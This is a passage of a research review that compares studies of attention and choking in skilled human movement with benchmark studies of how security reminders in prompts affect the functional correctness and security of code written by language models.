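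Arsal and colleagues take this as support for their view that experts keep cognitive control of what they do. It does count against the idea that experts perform without thinking. It is weaker evidence about the stroke itself, because the golfers were thinking aloud from the moment they picked up the ball, and much of what a good golfer thinks about before a putt is distance and line. Beilock and Carr had also found that experienced golfers mentioned more of this kind of assessment when they described a typical putt. A golfer can plan a putt at length and still make the stroke without consciously controlling it.

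### The case for conscious control

The philosopher Barbara Montero called the view under attack the principle of automaticity. As Terrien and colleagues summarise it, the principle holds that when all is going well, expert performance involves no self-reflection, planning, prediction, deliberation or mental effort. This is a much broader claim than the putting experiments could establish. They showed that monitoring one step of the swing does harm, but a great deal of thought about other things could still be useful.

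Toner, Montero and Moran argue that a fully automatic performer would adapt badly and be prone to slips. They also point out that experts are always trying to improve, even in competition, and that someone who can't attend to a movement can hardly correct it. Arsal and colleagues describe a related, earlier argument by K. Anders Ericsson. He argued that people practise everyday tasks, such as tying shoelaces, until they are good enough and then let the skill become automatic. People who want to excel resist this, because an automatic skill stops improving.

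In a 2011 study by Toner and Moran, expert golfers made a conscious change to fix something they thought was wrong with their stroke, and their putting did not suffer. Arsal and colleagues think this was because the golfers chose what to attend to, whereas in the experiments that found harm the researcher chose for them. Golfers told to say "stop" at the end of the follow-through were doing something they wouldn't normally do, and nobody had recorded their usual thoughts to see how far the instruction departed from them.

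This is a fair criticism of the golf experiment, but it applies less well to the soccer one. Reporting which side of the foot touched the ball is just as artificial with the left foot as with the right, yet it helped when players used the left. Toner and Moran's result also shows only that conscious adjustment did no detectable harm to putting, and an improvement would have been better evidence for the defenders of attention. The same study also provides some support for the other side. When the 18 golfers were asked for their thoughts after ten normal putts, they reported only 39 in total, and the most frequent was about just looking at the target.

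Beilock and colleagues had already allowed for much of what the critics argue. They distinguished attention to the steps of a movement from attention to the plan before it and the result after it. In a 1989 study they cite, attention to goals and results hurt people while they were learning a task and helped them once they were proficient, the reverse of the effect of attention to the steps. They also allowed that experts may need to break a movement down during practice to change it, and expected performance to get worse before it improved.

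Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose the mesh account of how thought and automatic control work together. Performers use cognitive control mainly for the higher levels of a task, such as strategy, and leave the mechanics largely to automatic processes, because the mechanics change little from one occasion to the next. A driver, for example, brakes in much the same way each time but has to think continuously at a difficult junction. The division is flexible, so the driver can also attend to braking when conditions become unusual.

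The mesh account and the explicit monitoring account can both explain why golfers putt worse when they have to monitor their follow-through on a flat indoor carpet. On the mesh account, the mechanics needed very little control, because the putts were all between 1.2 and 1.5 metres and the golfers had already made 20 of them. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need a situation where experts have to control the mechanics, such as a strange green or a minor injury. If the mesh account is right, attention to the movement should help there. The golfers with the S-shaped putter were close to this situation. They attended more and putted worse, but the putter itself would have made them worse, so their scores can't show whether the attention helped.

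Distraction theory can also be used to argue that thinking helps skilled performers. *Choking Under Pressure*, an essay on a philosophy blog, points out that if anxiety harms performance by impairing working memory and executive control, then the performer must have been using them. Experts who choke this way would be thinking too little. The argument works for strategy in sport, where a tired or worried player makes bad decisions. It is less persuasive for a short putt, because counting backwards seems to help.

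Interviews with athletes suggest a third possibility between watching a movement and being unaware of it. Terrien and colleagues call it pre-reflective awareness, meaning that people experience what they are doing without making it an object of thought. They interviewed two elite windsurfers about a speed test of less than three minutes, using film of the test to help them relive it. The riders' attention moved among several things as they judged and adjusted their own performance. This detail is valuable, but it comes from two people's recollections, and we can't tell from it whether the awareness made them faster or they would have done equally well without it.

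### Stopping a movement

Skilled performers sometimes need to cancel a movement they have already begun, as when a baseball batter stops a swing at a bad pitch. A person who is consciously following the movement might be quicker to stop it, even if the same attention makes the movement less fluent.

In a 2012 experiment by Beilock and Gray, novice and skilled golfers putted on an indoor green, and on a third of the strokes a tone signalled them to stop. The novices stopped sooner, especially when the tone came during the downswing. Beilock and Gray reasoned that the novices were already attending to the stroke, while the skilled golfers first had to turn their attention to it.

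The golfers may have differed in other ways, so You, Weng and colleagues (2024) set out to vary attention directly in three online experiments, reported in *The effects of conscious movement investment on inhibiting a simple response*. In the first, 41 people pressed one of two keys when they saw a green arrow and did nothing when the arrow was red. They had to attend to the movement of their finger in one condition and of the key in the other. They all also filled in the Movement Specific Reinvestment Scale.

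The instruction made no difference. People wrongly pressed a key on 2% to 3% of the red arrows in either condition, whether their reinvestment scores were high or low. They also pressed just as quickly and accurately on the green arrows, so attending to the finger did not disrupt the movement. Pressing a key may be too simple to need much control. People may also not have followed the instruction, since the researchers did not check whether they did.

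The second experiment used the same people and a harder task. The arrow was always green, but on a fifth of the trials the circle around it turned red shortly afterwards, and people then had to cancel the key press. Nobody can observe directly how long cancelling takes, so You and colleagues estimated it by treating each trial as a race between going and stopping:

stopping time = the reaction time by which the going process would have won − the average delay before the stop signal

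If a person fails to stop on 45% of the stop trials, the fastest 45% of their ordinary responses must finish before the stopping process does. With 300 ordinary trials, the 135th fastest reaction time marks when the stopping process finishes. If that time is 420 milliseconds and the stop signal came after 160 milliseconds on average, stopping took 260 milliseconds.

You and colleagues expected people with high reinvestment scores to stop faster than people with low scores. The high scorers were slower on average (277 milliseconds, compared with 258), but the difference was not significant (p = .11).

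For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 40 new people and tried to reduce their capacity for conscious control. Half copied out a text while leaving out every "a" and "i", which meant constantly overriding their typing habits, and the other half copied it normally. Everyone did a stopping task before and after. The copying did not tire people as intended. Some who copied normally felt drained and some who left out letters didn't, so the researchers regrouped everyone by how depleted they said they felt.

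In the regrouped data, people with high reinvestment scores who felt depleted took longer to stop than they had before (p = .05). The other three groups did not change reliably. You et al. infer that conscious control had been helping these people to stop, so they stopped more slowly when they had less of it.

One result at the edge of significance is weak evidence for that. The regrouping lost the benefit of random assignment and left only about ten people in each group. If conscious control helps people to stop, those with high scores should also have stopped faster when they were fresh, but they did not in either experiment. The researchers also found no effect when they tested the idea directly by telling people where to attend. Their conclusion that conscious control aids stopping only under particular combinations of person and task is possible, but it is hard to distinguish from a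 chance finding.

The golf experiment is the better evidence that monitoring helps people to stop, because people have far more to control in a putt than in a key press. But You and colleagues mention a later study in which they had people halt a putting stroke. It suggested that the link between conscious control and stopping may be indirect, through changes in the swing itself. For example, if conscious control makes people swing more slowly or less smoothly, that alone may make the stroke easier to interrupt.

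## The constrained action hypothesis and the dispute over its evidence

Reinvestment and explicit monitoring are mainly theories about how an existing skill goes wrong. In separate research on what people should attend to while performing or learning any movement, researchers usually conclude that people should focus on the movement's effects rather than on their own bodies. Most researchers in motor learning came to accept this, but the evidence for it is now in serious doubt. That doubt matters here because the research includes a very large number of experiments on attention to one's own movements.

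### The ski simulator and the balance board

According to Human Kinetics' *The Benefits of an External Focus*, Gabriele Wulf got the idea from windsurfing, after noticing the effect of shifting her attention from her body to the board. In 1998 she tested it with Markus Höß and Wolfgang Prinz on a ski simulator, a platform on wheels that slides from side to side against the pull of elastic bands. Over three days, 33 people made slalom-like movements on it, trying to push the platform as far as they could each way.

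*Focus of attention in musical learning and music performance* (Hohagen and Immerz, 2024) quotes the instructions. One group had to "exert force on the outer foot" and another had to exert it on "the outer wheels". The wheels were directly below the feet, so both groups were pushing in practically the same place. A third group received no instruction about attention. The group that attended to the wheels made wider movements than the other two, both during practice and in a later test without instructions.

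In a second experiment, people learned to keep a tilting board level while focusing on either their feet or markers on the board in front of their feet. In a test without instructions after two days of practice, those who had focused on the markers made fewer balance errors. Shea and Wulf (1999) concluded from such results that instructions about how to coordinate the body, which teachers of movement typically give, might not be the best way to teach.

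Wulf and her colleagues had no good explanation at first. They pointed to the theory that the brain represents actions and their perceived effects in a common form, but Wulf later judged it too abstract to predict that one focus would work better than the other.

### What the hypothesis claims

In 2001, Wulf, Nancy McNevin and Charles Shea proposed the constrained action hypothesis. It holds that a person who attends to a body movement tries to control it consciously, which interferes with automatic processes and worsens performance, while attending to the movement's effect lets those processes run without interference.

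The constrained action hypothesis is close to explicit monitoring theory but covers more people. The learners on the balance board were beginners. Explicit monitoring theory predicts that beginners benefit from attending to their movements, whereas the constrained action hypothesis predicts that they do worse. One defence of that prediction is that even someone new to the board has had a lifetime's practice at staying upright. Unlike reinvestment theory, the hypothesis doesn't require the person to know any rules.

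Wulf, McNevin and Shea tested the hypothesis by measuring automaticity on the balance board in two ways. While balancing, learners had to respond as fast as they could to an occasional signal. The less attention balancing takes, the faster they should respond, and learners with an external focus did respond faster. The researchers also measured how often learners adjusted the board. Reflexes produce fast, small corrections, whereas deliberate corrections tend to be slower and larger, so frequent adjustments suggest that many of the corrections are reflexive. The external-focus group adjusted the board more often and also balanced better.

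Both findings have other possible explanations. Attending to one's feet may be more demanding than attending to a marker, in which case slow responses show that the instruction took up attention but not that it interfered with anything automatic. A person who balances well has only small tilts to correct, so frequent fine adjustments could be a result of good balance rather than its cause.

Strick, Markwell and colleagues (2023), in *The location of an internal focus of attention differentially affects motor performance*, review later evidence from muscles and nerves. In some experiments, the muscles of people with an internal focus were more active but produced less force. In others, people with an internal focus tensed opposing muscles together when jumping or throwing darts. When people repeatedly bent and straightened one leg, they moved faster and more regularly with an external focus.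 These findings suggest that the focus changes the movement itself as well as its outcome. The claim that this change is a loss of automatic control is still an inference.

### Does an internal focus do harm?

An external focus could produce better performance than an internal one because the external focus helps, because the internal focus harms, or both. The analogy with security reminders holds only if an internal focus harms performance, because experiments on reminders compare a model given a reminder with a model given none.

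The evidence on this point fits the hypothesis poorly. *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that in most studies with an uninstructed group, that group did about as well as the internal-focus group, and both did worse than the external-focus group. Taken at face value, this result suggests that telling people to attend to their bodies did not harm their performance. Chua and colleagues mention one possible explanation. Uninstructed people often report attending to their bodies, or to a mixture of things, anyway. That would reconcile the result with the hypothesis, but it would also mean that the instruction changed little.

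Strick and colleagues did find that focusing on the body impaired performance. They asked 29 male students, untrained in the event, to make two standing long jumps under each of five instructions. When asked only to do their best, the students jumped 206 cm on average. They averaged 199 cm when told to focus on swinging their arms, 195 cm when told to focus on their toes, 193 cm for their hips and 192 cm for their knees. All four reductions were statistically significant.

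The design also addresses a common criticism, that internal instructions often direct people's attention to something irrelevant. In an experiment by Pelleck and Passmore, for example, golfers had to focus on keeping their weight even over both feet while putting. Novices putted less accurately from five metres with this instruction than when they focused on their hands and elbows or on the target. Strick and colleagues therefore chose parts of the body that matter in a jump. But they didn't include an external instruction, so their students may have jumped less far simply because they had an extra instruction to follow.

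### The case from pooled studies

Single experiments of this size are too imprecise to settle much, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. They usually report Hedges' g, which is a difference measured in standard deviations, like the d of the soccer experiment, with a small correction for small samples. In the long jump experiment the standard deviation was roughly 23 cm, so a g of 0.26 would be a difference of about 6 cm.

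Chua and colleagues, a team that includes Wulf, conducted the most comprehensive meta-analysis. They separate performance, measured while people follow the instruction, from learning, measured at least a day later without any instruction. Retention tests of learning repeat the practised task, while transfer tests change it slightly, for example by moving the target. The external focus was better for performance (g = 0.26), retention (g = 0.58) and transfer (g = 0.58). It was also associated with more economical muscle activity (g = 0.83).

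These figures leave out results that Chua and colleagues classed as outliers. For performance, they removed 18 of 100 effects, which lowered the average from 0.38 to 0.26. The share of variation due to real differences between studies, rather than chance, fell from 76% to 14%. Removing the outliers gives a more cautious average, but it hides how widely the results differ.

The distance between the body and the effect a person attends to may also matter. In *Increasing the distance of an external focus of attention enhances learning* (2002), people learned to balance while attending to markers at different distances from their feet, and the farther markers helped more. Researchers call a focus far from the body distal and one close to it proximal. In darts, the bullseye is distal and the flight of the dart is proximal.

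Zang, Guo and Wang (2025), in *The farther, the better*, pooled 20 trials with 497 participants. A distal focus beat a proximal one by 0.30 standard deviations and an internal one by 0.59. The advantage of a distal over an internal focus was 0.94 among experienced performers, but 0.13 and not significant among novices. Chua and colleagues had found no reliable difference between skill levels.

If Zang and colleagues are right, the pattern fits explicit monitoring theory better than the constrained action hypothesis, because attention to the body harms performance most when there is a practised routine to disrupt. But their comparison uses six sets of results from experienced performers, which disagree strongly with one another, and five from novices. Chua and colleagues' finding of no difference between experts and novices is little more certain, because their estimates for experts were too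 imprecise to rule out a large one.

The dispute over skilled athletes is older. Toner and Moran argued in 2015 that elite athletes must alternate between internal and external focus to keep improving. Wulf replied that they had misunderstood the effect, and Toner and Moran rejected that criticism in *On the importance of critical thinking* (2016). Chua and colleagues describe such claims about experts as more conceptual than empirical.

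### Correcting for missing results

A meta-analysis can only include results that someone has reported. Suppose that where people focus their attention makes no difference to performance, and forty laboratories each run a small experiment. By chance, some will find a sizeable advantage for the external focus and others a disadvantage of similar size. If all the favourable results are published but only half of the rest are, the published average will show an advantage that doesn't exist. Including more studies selected in this way makes the estimate look more precise but doesn't correct the error.

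McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed Chua and colleagues' data with methods that try to undo this selection. One method estimates how likely results with different p-values are to be published. If non-significant results appear half as often as significant ones, for instance, each one that does appear has to stand for two. Another uses the size of the studies. A small study has a large standard error and needs a large effect to reach significance, so selective publication makes small studies report larger effects than big ones. One can fit a line to this pattern:

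observed effect = a + b × standard error

The value of a is the corrected estimate, the effect one would expect from a study so large that its standard error was zero. A variant replaces the standard error with its square.

Because nobody knows which kind of selection took place, McKay and colleagues fitted 36 models that combined different assumptions about selection, whether there was an average effect, and whether effects varied between studies. They then averaged the models, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better.

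| Outcome | Chua and colleagues, all effects | Chua and colleagues, without outliers | McKay and colleagues, corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.01 (0 to 0.17) |
| Retention | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.15 (−0.17 to 0.74) |
| Transfer | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.62) |
| Muscle activity | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.06 (−0.35 to 0.69) |
| Distal over proximal focus | 0.34 | 0.22 | −0.01 (−0.38 to 0.30) |

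On the long jump scale, the corrected effect on performance is about two millimetres. The data fitted an average effect of zero nearly six times better than a nonzero one. For retention the ratio was only 1.3, which is close to no evidence either way.

The corrected averages include models in which the average effect is exactly zero, and these models received half of the initial weight. The 0.15 for retention therefore averages over the possibilities of no effect and some effect. A ratio of 1.3 in favour of no effect leaves a probability of about 43% that there is an effect, and dividing 0.15 by 0.43 gives 0.35. So if an external focus does improve retention, the best guess for the size of the effect is 0.35, which is fairly useful. The same calculation for performance gives about 0.1 at most.

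### The defence

Chua and colleagues had anticipated the objection and concluded that no amount of publication bias could reduce their effects to zero. They excluded every significant result in favour of the external focus, and for performance the remaining 58 results still averaged 0.16 in its favour. This is a severe test if journals favour significant results and treat all others alike.

McKay and colleagues reply that researchers and editors may also prefer results that narrowly miss significance to those that miss it by a wide margin, or results in the expected direction to those that are not. The remaining results would then be biased too. The best-fitting models either included this kind of selection or were based on study size. For transfer, even Chua and colleagues' own test gives their conclusion little support, because the nine remaining results averaged 0.10 with an interval that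 included zero.

A better defence is that the correction may go too far, as McKay and colleagues accept. Small studies can report larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as closer supervision or tasks where attention matters more, and a method that treats the whole pattern as bias will then remove some of the real effect. This worry is reasonable when results vary as much as they do here. But none of the studies was preregistered, meaning that no researchers publicly committed to an analysis before seeing their data, so it is hard to know how much of the correction is excessive.

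Studies may also have missed a real effect because participants didn't attend to what they were told to. McKay and colleagues could not account for this because, in their view, nobody has a validated way of checking what participants attend to.

### Results that point the other way

*Beyond the pooled mean* (Zeng, Zhang and Wang, September 2026) examines the spread of the individual results. Its data are Chua and colleagues' set before the outliers were removed, although the paper describes them as a larger collection. Of the 100 performance effects, 14 favoured the internal focus, as did 7 of the 49 retention effects and 7 of the 23 transfer effects.

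They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the true effect in a new, similar study would probably lie. The interval was −0.33 to 1.09 for performance and −0.65 to 2.01 for retention, and the intervals for the other outcomes also included zero. A coach who switches to external instructions therefore can't count on an improvement, even before accounting for publication bias.

To measure how much the evidence conflicts, Zeng and colleagues treated each result as a bell curve around its estimate and pooled the curves. When the pooled average is positive, the average size of an effect, ignoring its sign, splits into two parts:

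average size = average effect + 2 × average negative part

The negative part measures how often the curves fall below zero and by how much. It made up 13.5% of the total for performance and 36.4% for transfer, so the evidence for transfer is the most divided. Some of the negative part is only imprecision, though, because a small study has a wide curve that will extend below zero even if the true effect is positive.

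Zeng and colleagues conclude that the recommendation to use an external focus still holds after correction for bias. However, the only correction they tested was trim-and-fill, a simpler method that adds hypothetical studies to make the spread of results symmetrical, and it lowered the performance effect by just 0.09. This doesn't resolve McKay and colleagues' objection, because their correction removed nearly all of the effect.

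### How strong the human effect now looks

An external focus probably has a very small average advantage over an internal focus during performance, and may have none. It could still moderately benefit learning, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. The effect also seems to vary a great deal between situations, plausibly because of differences in skill or in how researchers ran and reported their studies. The evidence no longer supports the claim that attention to one's body generally makes movement worse.

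Chua and colleagues excluded studies of skill-focused attention, so these figures don't cover the experiments in which experienced golfers and soccer players monitored their own technique, and nobody has corrected those results downwards. They may still be inflated, because they come from small samples in a neighbouring field, and selective publication tends to favour small studies that find large effects. Even the soccer result, which contrasts the players' two feet, still needs a large, preregistered replication.

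### What counts as internal or external

Chua and colleagues define an internal focus as concentration on the movements of the body, and an external focus as concentration on the intended effect of those movements, such as the motion of a tool, a hit on a target or the spiral of a thrown ball. The distinction depends on what the performer attends to, not on the physical action, so concentrating on the foot is an internal focus and concentrating on the wheel beneath it is an external one.

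An external focus still has to concern the task. Listening for a tone while putting is a distraction, so it counts as neither an internal nor an external focus. Attending to one's breathing on a long run is also a separate category, because the runner is monitoring a sensation rather than the execution of a movement.

A baseball bat is a hard case. A batter who monitors how the bat is moving is attending to a step of the skill, as the soccer players did. But the bat isn't part of the body, so Chua and colleagues class this focus as external. Whether attention is skill-focused and whether it is internal are therefore separate questions:

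| What the performer attends to | A step of the skill? | Internal or external? |
|---|---|---|
| Which side of the foot touches the ball | Yes | Internal |
| The motion of the bat | Yes | External |
| The target | No | External |
| An unrelated tone | No | Neither |

This complicates the golf experiment, in which golfers putted worse when they had to notice when the club head stopped. Strick and colleagues give the movement of the club as an example of an external focus. If the golfers were attending to the club, they putted worse because they were monitoring a step of the skill, not because they were attending to their bodies. Explicit monitoring theory would predict this result, but the constrained action hypothesis would not.

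The other hard case comes from a balance study that Zang and colleagues include. People stood on one leg and focused on controlling a laser pointer attached to their forehead. Zang and colleagues class this instruction as a proximal external focus, which fits the definition because a pointer is not a body part. But people could move the pointer only by moving their head, so the instruction was almost the same as one to keep the head still. It is doubtful whether people trying to steady the pointer were attending to anything other than their head.

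If the two kinds of focus are hard to tell apart when the effect is so close to the body, they may also have similar results. *Zur Wirkung externaler versus internaler Aufmerksamkeitsfoki beim Erlernen einer Bewegungsfertigkeit* describes an experiment in which 16 people learned to ride a pedalo, a small pedal-driven platform, with one focus or the other. The groups did not differ significantly, although with so few people only a very large difference would have been detectable.

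Researchers don't always apply the definition consistently. Zang and colleagues class Pelleck and Passmore's instruction about the hands and elbows as external, while Strick and colleagues class it as internal, which is surely right. Two of the 20 comparisons between distal and proximal focus use that instruction, so part of the apparent benefit of distance may come from the difference between external and internal focus.

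The division works less well for tasks with many possible things to attend to. Hohagen and Immerz collected 53 instructions from 15 experiments on music and needed nine categories to sort them. Musicians can attend to their fingers or the sound, but they can also attend to expression, a metaphor or communicating with an audience. None of those last three is plainly a body movement or its effect. A security reminder is similarly hard to classify, because it refers to a property of the finished program and a model has no body to attend to.

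## How security reminders change the correctness of generated code

In most of the movement experiments, researchers could not be sure that people attended to what the instructions named. This is less of a problem in experiments on language models. Researchers know exactly which words the model received, can give it the same task with and without a reminder, and can run the program to see whether it works. The model may still ignore the reminder, but then the security of its programs shouldn't change.

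Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded by a fixed method. On BaxBench, from 2025, security reminders lowered one leading model's functional correctness by 8 to 13 percentage points. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, from October 2026, a reminder lowered it by less than half a point on average across four recent models. Two other experiments from 2026 still found losses of more than five points, so the small average loss on that benchmark doesn't show that newer models no longer have the problem.

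### Three prompts for the same program

Each of the 392 tasks in BaxBench is to write the complete program behind an online service. Vero and colleagues created the tasks by pairing 28 scenarios, such as the web calculator, with each of 14 frameworks, which are ready-made libraries for building servers. The model reads a description of the requests the server must answer and writes the program in one attempt, without running it.

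Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoBaxBuilder* that a successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that survives every attack may still have weaknesses that nobody tested for. BaxBench can therefore make programs look more secure than they are, but not less secure.

Each task comes with three prompts. One doesn't mention security, one adds a generic reminder, and one adds an oracle reminder. The table shows the results for the programs Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote.

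| Prompt | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Doesn't work | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 32.9% | 20.7% | 46.4% | 61% |
| Generic reminder | 34.5% | 11.0% | 54.5% | 76% |
| Oracle reminder | 35.4% | 5.6% | 59.0% | 86% |

Functional correctness, the sum of the first two columns, fell from 53.6% to 45.5% with the generic reminder and to 41.0% with the oracle reminder. The joint rate, in the first column, rose slightly.

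The secure share in the last column can rise either because insecure programs become secure or because they stop working, so the large increase may not mean that the reminder made programs more secure. If the oracle reminder had only broken most of the insecure programs, reducing them from 20.7% to 5.6% of the total, the secure share would have been 32.9 ÷ 38.5, or about 85%, which is barely below the actual 86%.

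With the generic reminder, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by 9.7 points. The share that were both working and secure rose by only 1.6 points, while the share that didn't work rose by 8.1. The model therefore produced about five more broken programs for every additional program that was both working and secure. The ratio was almost the same with the oracle reminder (12.6 to 2.5). Some users might still accept this tradeoff, because people tend to notice a broken program sooner than a vulnerable one.

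A loss of 8.1 points is about 32 of the 392 tasks, and a loss of 12.6 points is about 49. These are large losses, but the tasks are not independent. Each scenario appears 14 times, so a single scenario whose functional tests reject a common security practice could account for up to 14 of the lost tasks. The total doesn't show whether the loss was spread over many scenarios or concentrated in a few. The loss did grow when the reminder became more specific, which is some evidence that the reminder caused it.

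Models that write a reasoning trace lost less correctness than the others on BaxBench. A model that plans its security checks in advance may be less likely to break something when it adds them. But *SecPI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini still lost accuracy on ordinary coding problems when the prompt asked for secure code.

### Choosing the weaknesses first

In practice, a person who wants a web server would probably ask an agent to write it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a benchmark called SusVibes in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*. Vibe coding means describing the software you want and accepting the code with little or no review.

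The benchmark has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects. To make a task, the researchers found a change in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix, and deleted the feature that contained the vulnerability. A model then wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. The project's own tests check that the new feature works, and the tests that the programmers added with their fix check for the old vulnerability. Some of these security tests accepted only one way of fixing it, so five software engineers reviewed them all and rewrote the ones that were too narrow to accept other ways of protecting the feature.

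These tasks are much larger than writing a calculator. The original programmers' solutions change 175 lines on average, in projects of about 236,000 lines. For the experiment on security guidance, Zhao and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in May 2025, with a scaffold called SWE-agent. The agent could take up to 200 steps and run its code along the way.

The standard prompt in SusVibes already included the instruction to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". Because every condition had this reminder, SusVibes can show the effect of adding more guidance to it, but not whether a generic reminder itself makes code less correct.

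Zhao and colleagues tried two additions. In the self-selection condition, the agent had to read a list of every type of weakness the benchmark covers, choose the ones most relevant to its task, save them in a separate file, and then write the code with those weaknesses in mind. In the oracle condition, the prompt told the agent to pay attention to the type of weakness the security tests would check for.

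| Guidance | Working programs | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder only | 57.0% (106 tasks) | 11.8% (22) | 21% |
| With self-selection | 50.0% (93) | 14.5% (27) | 29% |
| With oracle reminder | 55.4% (103) | 15.1% (28) | 27% |

Self-selection reduced the number of working programs by 13 and raised the number that were both working and secure by five. The oracle reminder reduced the first number by three and raised the second by six. The oracle reminder did less harm here, but it had been the more harmful of the two on BaxBench, so a more specific reminder doesn't always do more harm. However, the SusVibes oracle usually named only one weakness, and the agent had the generic reminder in both cases.

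The agent attempted each task once under each form of guidance, and even two runs with identical prompts would have given somewhat different results. The strength of the evidence from the 13-task loss therefore depends on how many tasks changed in either direction. If 24 tasks changed for the worse and 11 for the better, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. If 37 changed for the worse and 24 for the better, the net loss would still be 13, but chance would produce a split that uneven about 12% of the time. The loss of three tasks with the oracle reminder is too small to be evidence of an effect by itself.

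#### Gains and losses on the same tasks

The joint rate rises by the same amount whether five programs become secure and nothing else changes, or 15 become secure and ten that were already secure stop working. To distinguish such cases, Zhao and colleagues made a transition matrix that sorts each task by its result under the generic reminder and its result under self-selection. There are three possible results (not working, working but insecure, working and secure), so the matrix has nine cells, which give the share of all tasks with each pair of results.

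In the matrix, insecure programs often became secure, but working, secure programs also often stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall gain was small because two trends opposed each other. The agent becomes better at recognising risks and defending against them, but it may also concentrate so much on security that it overlooks functional requirements or unusual cases, and so breaks programs it would otherwise have got right.

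They then measured each trend separately:

gain in security = the secure share of programs, among tasks the agent solved under every form of guidance

loss of function = the share of failures, among tasks the agent solved securely under the other forms of guidance

Self-selection had the largest loss of function. Its programs were about as secure as those written with the oracle reminder, or slightly more so.

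The two trends are plausible, but the matrix would show some movement in both directions even if self-selection had no effect. Only 22 programs were both working and secure under the generic reminder, and the agent probably got some of these right by luck and would often get them wrong on another run. We would need to compare two runs with the same generic reminder to know how many of the 22 would have been lost anyway. The measure of lost function also covers few tasks. It can include at most 50 for self-selection, because the agent produced 22 working, secure programs with the generic reminder and 28 with the oracle reminder, some of them for the same tasks.

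It is also unclear whether the security content itself caused the loss. The agent chose an average of 7.2 types of weakness for each task, although the tests targeted only 1.1. About nine in ten of its choices were wrong, and it still missed at least a third of the weaknesses the tests targeted. The agent also had to read a long list, produce an extra file and keep around six irrelevant warnings in mind, any of which might have distracted it from building the requested feature. Having it choose from an equally long list on another subject, such as ways to make programs faster, would show how much of the loss is due to security.

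Among programs that worked, the agent had identified more of the relevant weaknesses when the program was secure (67%) than when it was not (56%). Zhao and colleagues think choosing the risks may also help the agent understand how they apply to the task, which would explain how self-selection could match the oracle reminder in security despite so many wrong choices.

### One sentence for four recent agents

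The Last Secure Code Benchmark uses 150 real vulnerabilities, including 35 from Java applications that security experts supplied. Wu and colleagues made three tasks from each, 450 in total. An agent has to fill in missing functions, rewrite whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The missing code averages 155 lines in the smallest kind of task and 4,120 in the largest.

The instructions in the main experiment never mentioned security. Wu and colleagues then ran four of the agents on all 450 tasks again, adding a one-sentence instruction to satisfy the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Each table entry gives the rate without the added sentence and then with it.

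| Model | Functional correctness | Change | Joint rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | −1.5 | 24.7% → 46.2% | +21.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | +2.5 | 22.0% → 37.6% | +15.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | +0.5 | 21.3% → 38.2% | +16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | −3.2 | 18.0% → 19.1% | +1.1 |

With a security reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote seven fewer working programs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fourteen fewer, while GLM-5.3 wrote two more and Qwen3.8-Max eleven more. Together, the four models wrote eight fewer working programs out of 1,800 attempts.

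Each agent attempted every task once with the sentence and once without it, so chance affects these differences too. For a model that solves about 89% of 450 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is:

√(2 × 0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 450) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solves fewer tasks, the standard error is about 3 points. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller, because both runs used the same tasks and some tasks are always easy or always hard. Even so, none of the four changes is clearly different from zero. The average change over all four models is a loss of 0.4 points, with a smaller standard error of about 1.2, so an average loss of more than 3 points is unlikely. A loss as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would have been obvious.

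For three of the models, the joint rate rose by far too much to be chance. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 111 programs that were both working and secure to 208, a gain of 97, and lost seven working programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BaxBench, by contrast, had lost five working programs for every one it gained. Ignoring the reminder can't explain why GPT-5.6-Sol lost so few working programs.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more like the older model: it lost fourteen working programs and gained five that were both working and secure. It was also the weakest agent before the reminder. Wu and colleagues' experts reviewed its failed attempts in the main experiment and found that it often attributed errors to its environment instead of running the project's build scripts. An agent that doesn't check its work is unlikely to repair anything a reminder leads it to break. This explanation is tentative, because it rests on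 a single model and a change that could be due to chance.

The reminder helped more with some kinds of weakness than with others. The three stronger models reached a joint rate of about 50% on tasks involving unsafe file paths, memory-handling errors, or untrusted data that the program converts into objects. They made very little progress on tasks where the program had to withhold private information or refuse to fetch certain addresses. Wu and colleagues conclude that a reminder doesn't make an agent consider which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

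This may also help explain why the sentence reduced the number of working programs so little. If an agent never attempts a defence, the defence can't interfere with the rest of the program. A more demanding reminder that led agents to attempt the harder defences might reduce that number further.

### What changed between the experiments

BaxBench and the Last Secure Code Benchmark differ in the strength of the models, whether a model can run its code, and the wording of the reminder. Any of these differences could explain the smaller loss, and neither team varied them one at a time.

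Stronger models are an obvious explanation. Without a reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a working program for just over half of the BaxBench tasks. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested the 28 scenarios in one framework, and 26 of the programs worked without a reminder. A model that can reliably write the basic program may be able to add security checks without making mistakes elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results fit this explanation, since it was the weakest of the four models and had the largest loss.

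Being able to run and test code should also matter, since an agent can repair mistakes that would stay in a BaxBench program. But testing can't fully protect correctness, because the SusVibes agent could run its code and still wrote fewer working programs with self-selection.

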